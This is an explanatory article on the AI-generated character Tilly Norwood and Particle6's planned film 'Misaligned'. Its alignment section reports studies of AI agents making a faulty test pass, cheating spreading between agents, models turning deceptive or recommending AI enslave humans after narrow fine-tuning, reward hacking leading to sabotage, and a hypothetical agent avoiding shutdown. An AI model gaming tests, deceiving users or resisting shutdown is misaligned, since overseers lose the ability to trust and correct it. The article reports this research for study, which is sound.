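# The casting of the AI actress Tilly Norwood in the feature film Misaligned

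## What Particle6 announced, and who Tilly Norwood is

*Misaligned* is a planned feature film starring Tilly Norwood, a character that the London production studio Particle6 generates with artificial intelligence (AI). Particle6 announced the film on Monday 6 July 2026. It would be the first feature for both the studio and the character. According to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026), the press release described a "comedy-drama telling a coming-of-age story infused with existential AI chaos", in which an AI being gives up her guardrails, the training and filters that keep such a system from doing what its makers have ruled out. The title refers to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) calls the reference "rather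 on-the-nose".

Particle6 calls the film a hybrid production, meaning that conventional crew make it alongside AI specialists. In the fullest account of the announcement, published in the British trade magazine Televisual, the studio said it had already retrained its own team of more than 30 film-makers, actors and technologists and ran entry-level placements in AI production. On *Misaligned* it wants to extend this training to the wider industry, so that experienced crew learn the tools while making the film. According to TVBEurope's *Particle6 plans first full-length artificial intelligence feature film*, the directors, writers and editors would work beside the AI specialists from the start, with training and mentorship as part of the job.

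"Hybrid" here describes the crew and doesn't specify what will appear on screen. Particle6 says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it generates some productions entirely, mixes methods in others, and in some uses AI only for development or for work after the shoot. It did not say in the July announcement which approach *Misaligned* will take. It is unclear whether any human actor will appear in the film, or whether one will perform the lead through motion capture, which records a person's movements and expressions to animate a digital figure.

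Before the announcement, Particle6 had spent months making test scenes with the character. It wanted to know whether current tools could produce scripted drama that moves an audience, and whether the character could carry a story as its lead. Eline van der Velden, the founder and chief executive, concluded that AI can support "premium narrative filmmaking", but only with a great deal of human craft and time. Particle6 was judging its own experiment, and it did not say in the announcement what a scene cost or how long one took, which another producer would want to know first.

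### What was missing

Van der Velden is the only person named in the announcement as Televisual printed it. Particle6 did not identify a director, screenwriter or other cast members, or give a budget, financier, distributor or release date. The studio said that "major Hollywood directors, costume designers and composers" had approached it during the test scenes to see how its methods work. It did not name them, and their interest in its methods does not mean they agreed to make a film with it.

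This is normal for a project in early development, when a producer may have little more than a premise and a lead. But it means that almost everything one can say about *Misaligned* is about what its makers plan to do.

Press reports differ on how far the hiring had progressed. ABC News wrote that the film "has key collaborators attached", meaning they had agreed to work on it, while Televisual wrote that they were "currently being attached", meaning Particle6 was still signing them. Televisual's wording is very probably that of the press release, because its article repeats, almost word for word, long passages that ABC News quotes from the release, whereas ABC News paraphrased the line about collaborators. The day after the announcement, Drop Media's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026) also reported that the studio planned to recruit directors, writers, editors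 and other crew from the wider industry. Particle6 had not named any recruits by then.

### A studio casting its own character

Particle6 owns Tilly Norwood and is making the film, so no outside producer chose the character for the part. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role* that the role came "thanks to the British company that created her". Animation studios routinely put characters they own in their films, and people don't usually say that Disney cast Mickey Mouse. Van der Velden has compared Tilly to Mickey Mouse herself, in an interview with Jenny Priestley, *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*.

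A leading role is normally a sign of demand, because someone with money at risk has decided that the actor is worth hiring. *Misaligned* shows only that Particle6 is willing to back its own product. CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) pointed out that nobody had cast the character in a film between its launch in autumn 2025 and the announcement.

In September 2026, Van der Velden told the trade site Deadline that the studio had refused every part offered in a traditional film because the character was not made for that. According to the same report, which reached Dutch readers through Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026), there had been an enormous number of offers over the past year. Both accounts can be true, since an actor who refuses every offer also ends up with no roles. But Nieuws.nl names no producer or project, so an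 outsider cannot tell whether the offers were serious or publicity approaches.

### Van der Velden, Particle6 and Xicoia

Van der Velden is a Dutch actor and producer who founded Particle6 in 2015, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Creator defends AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026). According to IBC's *Eline van der Velden*, she trained as an actor, then took a master's degree in physics and spent a year in Lausanne working on a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. She went back to acting in Dutch television series, studied improvised comedy in Los Angeles and made her own comedy show, *Miss Holland*.

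Particle6 started out as a conventional production company. In its entry with Pact, the trade body for British independent producers, it says it regularly supplies Amazon Prime, BBC Education and BBC Three, and specialises in science and comedy for young people. One of its hits, *The Gender Bias Riddle* for BBC Three, had 14 million views by the company's count. Particle6 now describes itself as an "AI-first" studio and makes films, television and advertising for broadcasters and brands.

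Particle6 says in its FAQ that it has spent more than 15 years as a traditional production company, which conflicts with the 2015 founding date on its home page. In September 2026, van der Velden told an audience at the Zurich Film Festival that the studio had "grown eight-fold". The quotation in The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland* does not make clear whether she meant staff, revenue or something else.

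Van der Velden launched her other company, Xicoia, in September 2025 as an "AI talent studio" separate from Particle6. Its purpose, according to Advanced Television's *Particle6's Eline van der Velden launching AI talent studio* (2025), was to "create, manage and monetise a new generation of hyperreal digital stars" for films, podcasts, social media, advertising and video games. In principle, Particle6 makes productions and Xicoia develops and manages the characters in them, but the division is less clear in practice. Van der Velden founded and runs both companies, and reporters credit Tilly Norwood sometimes to one and sometimes to the other.

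It is also unclear how much of the technology is Particle6's own. At the launch, Xicoia was to build on DeepFame, a "proprietary avatar personality engine" from Particle6. But Particle6 says in its FAQ that "we don't create proprietary tools" and that it combines other companies' existing platforms. DeepFame may be the name of one such combination. That would make the two statements compatible, though "proprietary" would then overstate how much of DeepFame is Particle6's own.

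The public sees Tilly Norwood in pictures and video clips and can talk to it through a chatbot. Particle6 runs the character's Instagram, YouTube and TikTok accounts, and a website where visitors can chat with the character and buy hats and mugs, including an "Anti-Tilly" range for people who dislike the idea. Text on the site, written in the character's voice, calls Tilly "an awareness project" and "a piece of art", whereas a year earlier the talk was of stars to manage and monetise.

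### From a comedy sketch to a feature

The character made its debut in July 2025 in *AI Commissioner*, a Particle6 comedy sketch about television development. Most press accounts begin with the Zurich Summit, the industry conference of the Zurich Film Festival, where Van der Velden presented the character in September 2025 alongside the launch of Xicoia. She said that talent agencies, which she did not name, were interested in representing it. She was treating software as a competitor for agents' attention, and actors objected at once, as did SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 actors and other media performers. The dispute that autumn did far more than the sketch to make the character famous.

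Particle6 then made use of the argument in a music video, *Take the Lead*, released in March 2026, in which the character appears to sing about the public's hostility to it. film.at's *KI-Figur Tilly Norwood erhält eigenen Film „Misaligned“* (2026) describes the video as a first debut of sorts within the Tillyverse, the studio's name for the character's fictional world. Van der Velden said at the time that people were taking it "far too seriously", ABC News reported. Particle6 announced *Misaligned* four months after the video, and in September 2026 Van der Velden returned to Zurich, where the character answered questions from a screen.

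### The terms of the dispute

A generative video model is software that learns from large amounts of footage and then produces new video from a text description, a still image or another clip. The footage, images, sound and text it learns from are called its training data. In a common design, developers add random noise to real clips and train the model to remove it. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a clip that fits the description. A studio that wants the same face in every shot can give the model the same reference pictures each time.

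Union contracts distinguish between synthetic performers and digital replicas. A synthetic performer looks like a real actor but is not recognisable as any particular person, and Particle6 presents Tilly Norwood as one. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. The Tilly Norwood chatbot mentioned replicas of this kind at an appearance in Zurich in 2026. Asked which human actors it would like to work with, it named Tom Holland and Olivia Colman, "but only if it were their digital twins", according to The A.V. Club.

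A producer who wants a replica of Holland or Colman knows whom to ask, and the actor can refuse or set a price. Particle6 says Tilly Norwood's face belongs to no one, which would leave nobody to ask. An actor who objects to the character therefore has to object to the use of many performers' work in the training data or to the jobs that such characters might take. Both complaints are harder to establish than the theft of a likeness.

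### Where the film stands

In September 2026, Particle6 still listed *Misaligned* as "in development" on the character's website, with one still image and no credits or date. A short film, *Architectrix*, was at the same stage. The finished works on the page were the music video and an *Audition Tape*, both from 2026.

The studio's film news that month was about a different project, *Storm Dogs*, a family adventure about five dogs and a toddler. GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff* reported that Minkoff, who co-directed Disney's *The Lion King*, was in "advanced discussions" to develop and executive produce it. Several headlines, including Taylor (2026), *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With 'Lion King' Director Rob Minkoff*, put his name next to Tilly Norwood's, so readers could easily think he was directing *Misaligned*. That film had no publicly named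 director. Particle6 appears to have announced nothing further about it by early December 2026, so the writer, any human cast, the budget, the distributor and the release date are also unknown.

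## The plot of Misaligned and what it takes from AI alignment

Particle6 has published only a short synopsis of *Misaligned*, in a press release quoted by ABC News. The film takes place in the Tillyverse, a "surreal digital world located somewhere up in the Cloud". Tilly is an AI being with no real body, no childhood and no experience of her own, "only access to everyone else's". A "seductive rogue bot from the dark web" persuades her to give up her guardrails, and she begins to develop desires, impulses and ambitions. The more "terrifyingly human" she becomes, the more famous she gets, and she starts to feel ashamed "that her very being has been built on the whole of humanity".

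Two weeks later, Northeastern University's *Love it or loathe it, the movie ‘Misaligned’ is provoking debate* (2026) added a few plot details. The university's news service spoke to the Particle6 producer Lottie Webb for the article. Tilly has some core traits, which change as she moves between settings. The bot draws her into a quest to explore herself, and she comes away seriously doubting whether she has an identity at all.

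Nobody outside the studio can yet judge how the film treats AI alignment, because no script, scene or ending is public. Particle6 has not said who built Tilly in the story, what her guardrails prevented, what the bot wants or whether anyone comes to harm. Its publicist expected production to take about a year. For now, we can compare only the premise with alignment research, and a comedy may depart from that research on purpose.

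### What the title refers to

A developer who wants a chatbot to be helpful and honest cannot write down everything those words involve, so training uses a score as a simpler substitute. The language model behind the chatbot first learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing. The developer then sets it tasks, scores its answers and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Where the score differs from what the developer wants, training pushes the model towards higher scores. If people do the scoring and like agreement, for example, the model may learn to agree with them when they are wrong.

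The misalignment that researchers study usually starts with training that rewards the wrong thing. One well-studied form is reward hacking, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines as "earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded". For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem.

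An AI system can be misaligned without wanting anything or being conscious. Brian Ball, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, connects the film's title to the "alignment problem", which concerns the unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences of what an AI system does. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, makes a similar point using *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills the crew because it follows the logic of its mission. The commentary treats consciousness as a distraction from harm that AI systems already do by optimising exactly what people told them to. HAL illustrates the research problem better than Tilly does, at least as Particle6 has described her, because HAL does harm without anyone tempting it.

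Guardrails differ from alignment, although the two overlap. Some guardrails come from training, and others are placed around the model. *Gone Rogue?*, by the consultancy Forrester, lists several of the second kind, including standing instructions on how the model should behave while it runs, detectors that flag misbehaviour before the system acts, and limits on the other software it can reach. A model cannot "abandon" a detector that its operator runs on another machine.

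As an account of alignment, the synopsis also reverses the usual order of events. Tilly drops her guardrails and then acquires new aims. In the research, the wrong aim generally comes first, from training, and the guardrails are there partly in case that happens. Guardrails mostly limit what a system does, whatever its aims, so a well-aligned system without them would still have the aims its makers intended. The film's version makes more sense if Tilly had these desires all along and the guardrails suppressed them, which may be what the writers intend.

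### No childhood, but access to everyone else's

Tilly's starting point is the part of the synopsis closest to the technology. A language model has no childhood, and it produces sentences about grief, school or the taste of oranges because its developer trained it on what people wrote about those things.

"Access" is a little misleading, though, because training leaves a model with weights that reflect patterns across all the text. The model can reproduce some passages closely, but it does not generally keep a library of other people's memories to look things up in. Northeastern University's article describes Tilly as having the collective memory of humankind, "much like AI models themselves". That is fair as a metaphor, but it doesn't mean that a model knows what any of those people's lives were like.

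### Can one AI lead another astray?

Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested something close to the film's turning point in 17 experiments on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, sample size and predictions in writing beforehand. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model worked on a task and submitted an answer as one agent.

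Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. The agent was not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. If it could not finish the task as specified, it had to stop and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

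The film's idea that one AI system can corrupt another therefore has some basis in research. But the bot in the film is seductive, and in the experiments persuasion did very little. When the cheating agent posted a chat message endorsing its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning in the chat from an honest agent cut the number to 18, so the agents were not simply ignoring the chat. Vaid tried only one sort of endorsement, and a longer or cleverer appeal might have worked better.

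Official approval had a much larger effect. Vaid told some lone agents, which had no cheat to copy, that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team record and were not told this. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid prefers the explanation that the agents treated acceptance as permission, much as people break rules more readily when they see others do it and get approval. Vaid also considers the possibility that the record simply showed the agents a method that worked, which would explain why most of them copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected.

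Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not show which company's models resist cheating better, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

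To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

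The experiments differ most from the plot in how long the effect lasted. Tilly changes permanently, or at least for long enough to become famous. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, at 70% compared with 32%. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The weights never changed, so little could carry the habit forward once the context was gone.

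Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Breaking a rule about tests is not the same as abandoning guardrails in general. The experiments support a modest version of the film's premise, in which one system's misconduct makes similar misconduct more likely in another system that can see it.

### New desires and ambitions

A lasting change across a model's whole behaviour requires training. Training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the 2025 paper that introduced the term, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples concerned only code, but the resulting model gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set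 of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The broad effect disappeared, even though the code was the same. The model seems to have learned something like the character of an assistant that deceives its user, and not just a bad way of writing code.

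Evans has since described more results of this kind to Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview. After relatively small changes to the training data, models suggested stealing cargo from ships, put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party, and wrote a story about going back in time to kill the infant Einstein. Qureshi describes a "dial" that Evans's team found inside the models, which controls how much they behave this way.

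This is probably the closest that research comes to Tilly's transformation, in which a small push in one area changes her whole personality. But in these studies people chose the training data that changed the model, and no other machine persuaded it. The rogue bot's role could be realistic if its output ended up in the data that developers use to train later models. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack during training on realistic programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work. Vaid notes that it is still an open problem whether a cheat that one agent passes to others could have a lasting effect in this way.

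Evans also describes the danger in terms of how often misaligned behaviour occurs. If a billion people use a chatbot each month and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of encountering seriously misaligned behaviour, about a million people would encounter it, but most users would notice nothing wrong. That would be hard to turn into a coming-of-age story, which needs one character who changes.

"Desires" and "ambitions" are the film's words, but researchers do worry about systems that pursue goals of their own. An agent could do almost any long task better if it had more resources and nobody switched it off, so it might try to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This could look like ambition from the outside. The concern holds whether or not the agent feels anything.

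Misalignment also doesn't make a system "more human". Recommending cargo theft does not bring a model closer to having a childhood. Vaid's agents did conform to a group much as people do, but language models learn from human writing and pick up human patterns in their good behaviour as well as their bad. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, behaved like a conscientious employee when it reported the faulty test every time.

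### Fame, shame and the character's own critics

Fame might turn out to be the film's best idea about alignment. If audiences reward Tilly each time she moves further from what her makers intended, their attention works like a badly chosen score in training, and she becomes whatever the score favours. In the synopsis, her fame and humanity grow together, but it is unclear which drives the other. The script would be much closer to alignment research if the audience's attention, rather than the bot, caused the damage.

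Tilly's shame has no counterpart in the research on misalignment, where a system does not gain a conscience by losing its guardrails. It reflects the dispute over Tilly Norwood. Critics complain that developers trained the software behind the character on performers' work without consent, and in the film Tilly makes much the same complaint about herself. IBM calls the plot "fairly meta" and sees a pattern going back to the music video in March. Van der Velden clearly intends the parallel. She said in the announcement that beneath the comedy there was "something deeper about identity, performance, and our very human fears around AI", and that art would "most definitely be imitating life".

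Putting an opponent's accusation into the script can be honest or just a way to disarm critics, depending on what the film does with it. One difficulty already is that Tilly bears the shame for what went into her, though she is the only one involved who made no decisions. In the real dispute, people chose the training data, and other people chose to build a character with the resulting software. If the film leaves such people out, the audience may end up consoling Tilly for something her makers should answer for.

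Some critics have already reacted to the film, though they have had only the synopsis to go on. Euronews' *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood to make feature film debut* (2026) told readers to get ready to roll their eyes. Jason Donati, an animator at Northeastern University, called the story a "pretty standard Hollywood fish-out-of-water kind of trope", though he thought it original to have an AI bot question its own existence. Fictional machines have done that since at least *Blade Runner* in 1982, but a lead generated by software would be new.

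In Plugged In's *Four Christian Musings on AI Actress Tilly Norwood and Her New Movie*, Paul Asay, who reviews films for a Christian readership, compared the plot to Genesis, since in both a newly made creature meets a tempter, goes her own way and feels shame. This reading fits the synopsis better than the alignment reading does, because a story about temptation needs a character who can be tempted. The fit isn't perfect, since Adam and Eve's shame follows something they did, while Tilly is ashamed of what she is made from.

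Asay also picked out an answer that the character's chatbot gave Taffy Brodesser-Akner of the *New York Times Magazine* in *Scene Stealer* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026). She had asked what was keeping AI from taking over the world or murdering everybody. "Harm from AI usually doesn't look like a robot deciding to become evil," the chatbot replied, and it blamed people who build systems badly, give them too much autonomy or chase profit faster than safety. This is a better short account of misalignment than the plot of *Misaligned*, in which a robot more or less decides to go bad. But a chatbot's answer is not evidence about AI risk, and it does not commit Particle6 to anything.

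## Particle6's case for an AI actress

Eline van der Velden's main defence of Tilly Norwood is that the character does not compete with actors. At the end of September 2025, amid the first backlash, she wrote on Instagram that Norwood was "not a replacement for a human being, but a creative work". In the same statement, she asked people to judge AI characters "as part of their own genre, on their own merits", and not against human actors (Smith, 2025, *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*).

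Norwood's creator compared AI with animation, puppetry and computer-generated imagery (CGI). According to The Independent's *Creator of AI film star insists she’s not a replacement* (2025), she argued that such techniques offer new ways to tell stories without diminishing live acting. A drawn character can be the lead in a feature film, and few people think the animators took the role from an actor.

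In an interview at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon in November 2025, she divided the screen industry into traditional film and television, animation, and an "AI genre" that she called "very close to animation". She said Tilly Norwood should stay in the AI genre. The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator* prints the interview, which is the fullest account of her views.

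Audiences can see at a glance that Mickey Mouse is a drawing, but van der Velden wants her character to look real, which weakens the comparison. Her interviewer in Lisbon asked why Lil Miquela, an earlier computer-generated influencer, had caused no such alarm. "Because she looks more real," van der Velden said of Tilly Norwood. RightsTech's *Tilly Norwood Creator on Hollywood Backlash, Creating Jobs and Full AI Movies* (2025) summarises another interview from that month. According to that interview's headline, she doubts that people will "know the difference", apparently between fully AI films and ordinary ones. If she is right, viewers will need a label to know which genre they are watching. CGI is a closer match, since effects artists often want their work to pass unnoticed, but nobody treats CGI as a separate genre.

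### Craft, tools and training

Van der Velden has also called AI a "new tool" and "a new paintbrush", as Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) reported. She stresses that the tool needs a skilled user. In a July 2026 statement, published in full in Televisual's *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* (2026), she said that good AI drama takes a great deal of human craft and time, and added: "That's not a limitation of the technology. That's the point." The actors union had accused the character of "devaluing human artistry", and she replied, in RightsTech's summary, that making it took plenty of human artistry of a different kind. The music video *Take the Lead* opens with a notice crediting "18 real humans", including production designers, costume designers and editors.

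It is unclear how long this will remain true. Early in 2026 van der Velden told Priestley that she did not rule out a film made at the click of a button one day. By that autumn, Webb reports in *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, she was describing studios in China that could "create scenes at the push of a button". She told Webb that a premium film would still need a range of departments. But if the tools improve as fast as she expects, each film will need less human labour, which will weaken a defence based on that labour.

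She advises film workers to learn the tools now. She told Webb that in the coming decade "you will only have a job if you know how to use AI". The A.V. Club reported that at Zurich in September 2026 she said the hostility saddened her because it kept the traditional industry from taking part, "and that means they fall behind". She also wants people from film and television to write the rules for AI actors before technology companies do, which would be difficult if they refused to use the software.

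This advice is sensible for an editor or a costume designer if the tools are coming anyway, even one who dislikes Tilly Norwood. It offers less to actors, whose skill the tools imitate. Van der Velden also has a business interest in giving it, since Particle6 sells AI consultancy to other studios. She also argues that AI rescues productions that are short of money, and in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* she says the character has allowed her to hire people. Both are claims about employment that need figures to test them.

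### A character instead of a white paper

On the character's website, *Tilly Norwood*, Particle6 says that film people and AI developers "had stopped speaking the same language". Van der Velden thought that "nobody would read another report" about it, so she made an actress. She told the Zurich audience the same thing in 2026, saying the alternative had been "a boring white paper". She told Webb that she was "really happy" about the backlash because it moved the conversation forward.

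She has a point, since a white paper on synthetic performers would not have got a reaction from Emily Blunt, who read out parts of a press report about the character on a podcast and called the news "really, really scary." By March 2026 the actors union was negotiating over synthetic performers, and TheWrap, a Hollywood trade site, credited the character with drawing attention to them. But the union had already made AI a central issue of its four-month strike in 2023, so it did not need the warning. The argument also justifies a demonstration better than it justifies a feature film, because by now hardly anyone in the business can be unaware of the subject.

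### Digital twins

Van der Velden's most concrete offer to actors is the digital twin, her name for a photorealistic digital replica. As she described it to TheWrap in March 2026, an actor plays the scene on camera, in pyjamas and without make-up if they like. AI software then uses the footage to animate the actor's twin, which appears in full costume, make-up and lighting, for example in a medieval castle or on a spaceship. She thinks many actors would enjoy this because it is "more like a rehearsal room", where they can concentrate on emotion and forget how they look.

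She told The Ankler that Particle6 was already making digital twins of "some top talent", "only with explicit consent and fair compensation". She did not name them. A twin could let an elderly actor keep appearing in films, or a busy one be in a commercial while shooting two films elsewhere.

The commercial is a different proposal from the pyjamas. An actor away on a film set cannot also perform in the advertisement, so the twin's performance must come from a prompt, old footage or somebody else's movements. The actor earns a fee without acting, presumably in place of another actor who might have got the job.

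Van der Velden sees a chance for unknown actors to become known by playing a famous character through motion capture. Her example is *KPop Demon Hunters*, the Netflix animated hit that made its singers and voice actors famous. That could happen, but audiences heard those performers' own voices and could look up their names. An actor behind a digital face depends on the studio for credit and publicity, and a studio that owns the character may prefer the character to be the star. Tilly Norwood is not an encouraging example so far, because van der Velden herself performed as the character in *Take the Lead*.

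The technology may also fail to capture some of the actor's performance. Guy Ronen, chief operating officer of the AI start-up Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that live action remained a challenge for the technology, particularly the nuances of a performance.

By September 2026 the offer sounded more like a warning. Van der Velden told Webb that actors "need to be prepared to do motion capture" and to license out their avatars "to be ready for what's coming". Webb did not find this very reassuring for performers. Still, an actor with a licensed twin keeps their own face on screen and has some say over its use. Actors can do this without Tilly Norwood, so the digital twin is a better argument for AI in film than for this character.

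### Film-makers on her side

The named film-makers who have spoken in support defend the studio or the technology, not the character. Rob Minkoff, co-director of *The Lion King*, visited Particle6 in London and found "a group of filmmakers who care deeply about story, character and performance", GeekTyrant reported. He was speaking as the planned creative lead of the studio's family film *Storm Dogs*, so he has an interest in its success.

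The case for digital performers is stronger for *Storm Dogs* than for *Misaligned*. In Lisbon, van der Velden asked the audience to think about when it might be more ethical to use an AI actor than a real one. She would not give examples, but her interviewer brought up child actors and the abuse of animals on film sets. In *Storm Dogs*, five dogs carry a two-year-old girl home through flooded fields and over damaged bridges, and nobody should film that with a real child and real dogs. Particle6 plans to shoot the human roles conventionally and to create the toddler and the dogs with a mixture of live performance and AI. Tilly Norwood, by contrast, is supposed to be 24, and many actors could safely play a woman of that age.

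The producer Cary Woods, who made *Kids*, defends AI in film more generally. Woods (2026), in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, calls AI "another tool in the creative process" and points out that sound, digital cameras and CGI never removed the need for creative vision. His example is Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, which uses AI-generated video alongside archive material. Woods accepts that artists have legitimate worries about consent and pay. His account of history is a little too favourable, since the arrival of sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. Soderbergh's use of AI in a documentary is also very different from generating a lead actress.

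### From the next Scarlett Johansson to an awareness project

Van der Velden's best-known comparison for the character, "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", comes from a July 2025 interview with the trade publication Broadcast International, according to Michigan Public (2025). She later told Deadline, according to mxdwn, that she had imagined "global stardom" for the character and that "that's what she was built for".

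After the backlash she narrowed the claim. When her interviewer in Lisbon raised the comparison, she added "Of the AI genre", a limit missing from the July remark as Michigan Public quotes it. She also called the project "an IP play", meaning its value lay in owning the character, and likened the business model to the Marvel universe. Later in November she told Sky News that the character was "meant to stay in the AI genre and be a star in that". Newsio's *Creator of AI actress Tilly Norwood addresses claims she'll steal jobs* (2025) reproduces the interview.

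Van der Velden's assurance to actors came in December 2025. The headline of TheWrap's *Tilly Norwood Creator Says She ‘Underestimated’ AI Actress’ Impact* says she "Promises She Won't Take Roles From Real Actors". On 9 December, ABC News asked her about the Johansson and Portman remark. "That's not what she's here for and that's absolutely not my plan," she replied, according to Good Morning America's *Creator of AI actress Tilly Norwood responds to fears* (2025). The word "promises" is the headline writer's, and the plan she described is a weaker commitment.

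By March 2026, she was complaining that people took the character too seriously and telling ABC News that it was just "a bit of fun". But in an interview from about the same time, Priestley quotes her as saying, "I am building the next Disney".

The "awareness project" on the website in September 2026 has a more public-spirited purpose. Particle6 writes there that last year's message was "look what this can do" and this year's is "look what this needs". It calls for "real rules" on matters such as consent and credit, for laws that change as fast as the software does, and for cooperation between countries. Particle6 does not propose a specific rule or name one that it already follows.

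When she announced *Misaligned*, Van der Velden said her ambition had "always been" to show the creative industry what AI can do. This is probably partly true, since she told Priestley that the software had astonished her and that she felt compelled to show it to creative people in Britain. But Particle6 now writes on the site that getting people to talk about AI "was the entire point", which is hard to reconcile with her telling The Ankler that she was "totally not expecting that reaction". She also told The Ankler that she had thought talks with agents would be uncontroversial because the agency CAA had signed Lil Miquela in 2020. It seems more likely that she set out to build a valuable star, expected it to show off the technology as well, and put the demonstration first once the talk of stardom had provoked hostility, though the commercial plan continued throughout.

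### Does a lead role fit the December assurance?

When ABC News reported the plan for *Misaligned*, it reminded readers of what van der Velden had said in December. A lead role in a feature looks like the kind of job an actor would want, but whether casting Norwood breaks van der Velden's word depends on what she had ruled out.

She had never ruled out films. In the same December interview, she hoped for "lots of different films" in which Tilly could star. But she rejected work in traditional film, and by November 2025 she said she had already turned down a feature "with real actors". Her position was much the same in September 2026, when she told Webb that Particle6 would use the character "in AI productions, but not to replace the real".

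Tilly in *Misaligned* is an AI being who lives in a digital world, and Particle6 is developing the film for the character, so the part would not exist without her. The studio's answer is therefore that no human actor was in line for the role and none has lost it. Taken narrowly, that is consistent with what van der Velden said in December.

This argument may not reassure actors much. Humans often play artificial beings, as Scarlett Johansson did when she voiced an operating system in *Her* (2013). A studio that owns a character can also write any new role for it, so a role's being new would justify almost any casting. A rule limiting Tilly Norwood to AI roles would reassure them more, but van der Velden has not adopted one. She told TheWrap that she made the character because she wanted to "play multiple different characters through her", which suggests a wider range of parts.

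She can fairly say that she has kept to the AI genre if AI characters and digital twins play the other parts. But *Misaligned* will look much like the feature she said she had refused if human actors appear beside the character.

Her assurance also holds only while she controls the character. She told The Ankler she hoped somebody might eventually want to buy it, and what she said on television would not bind a buyer. A rule for the whole industry would protect actors better, and she has said she would not let AI actors take real actors' jobs if she were in charge of the guidelines.

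## The case against, from the actors union and from sceptics

SAG-AFTRA (2025) responded to Tilly Norwood's launch with a statement dated 30 September, three days after van der Velden presented the character in Zurich. The union made half a dozen claims in three short paragraphs, and a reader could accept some and reject others. Reporters have quoted the statement ever since as if it were a single objection.

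The union said that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program. Particle6 could hardly dispute that a program generated the character, since Van der Velden had called the character's first sketch "100% AI generated", according to News Sniffer's *Emily Blunt and Sag-Aftra join film industry condemnation of ‘AI actor’*. Whether such a character can be an actor depends on how one uses the word, and reporters use it loosely. In July 2026, CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* said both that the character "is not a sentient being" and that the studio had "taught her to act". The union has a practical reason to care about the word. Agents represent actors and producers hire them, so once a studio's product counts as an actor, a producer can compare its price with a person's.

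The most serious accusation was that the program had been trained on the work of "countless professional performers" without permission or payment. The union gave no evidence for this in its statement.

The union also said that the character has no emotion and no life experience to draw on. Mickey Mouse also lacks both, so the disagreement is about whether that matters.

The union also said that, "from what we've seen", audiences are not interested in computer-generated content "untethered from the human experience". The character had appeared very little by then. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (2025), a Reuters report, said its official launch was 20 seconds of screen time in a short parody with 16 AI-generated characters. The word "untethered" also makes the union's claim hard to refute. Audiences have paid to see computer-generated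 films since *Toy Story* in 1995, but the union would presumably say that plenty of human experience went into those.

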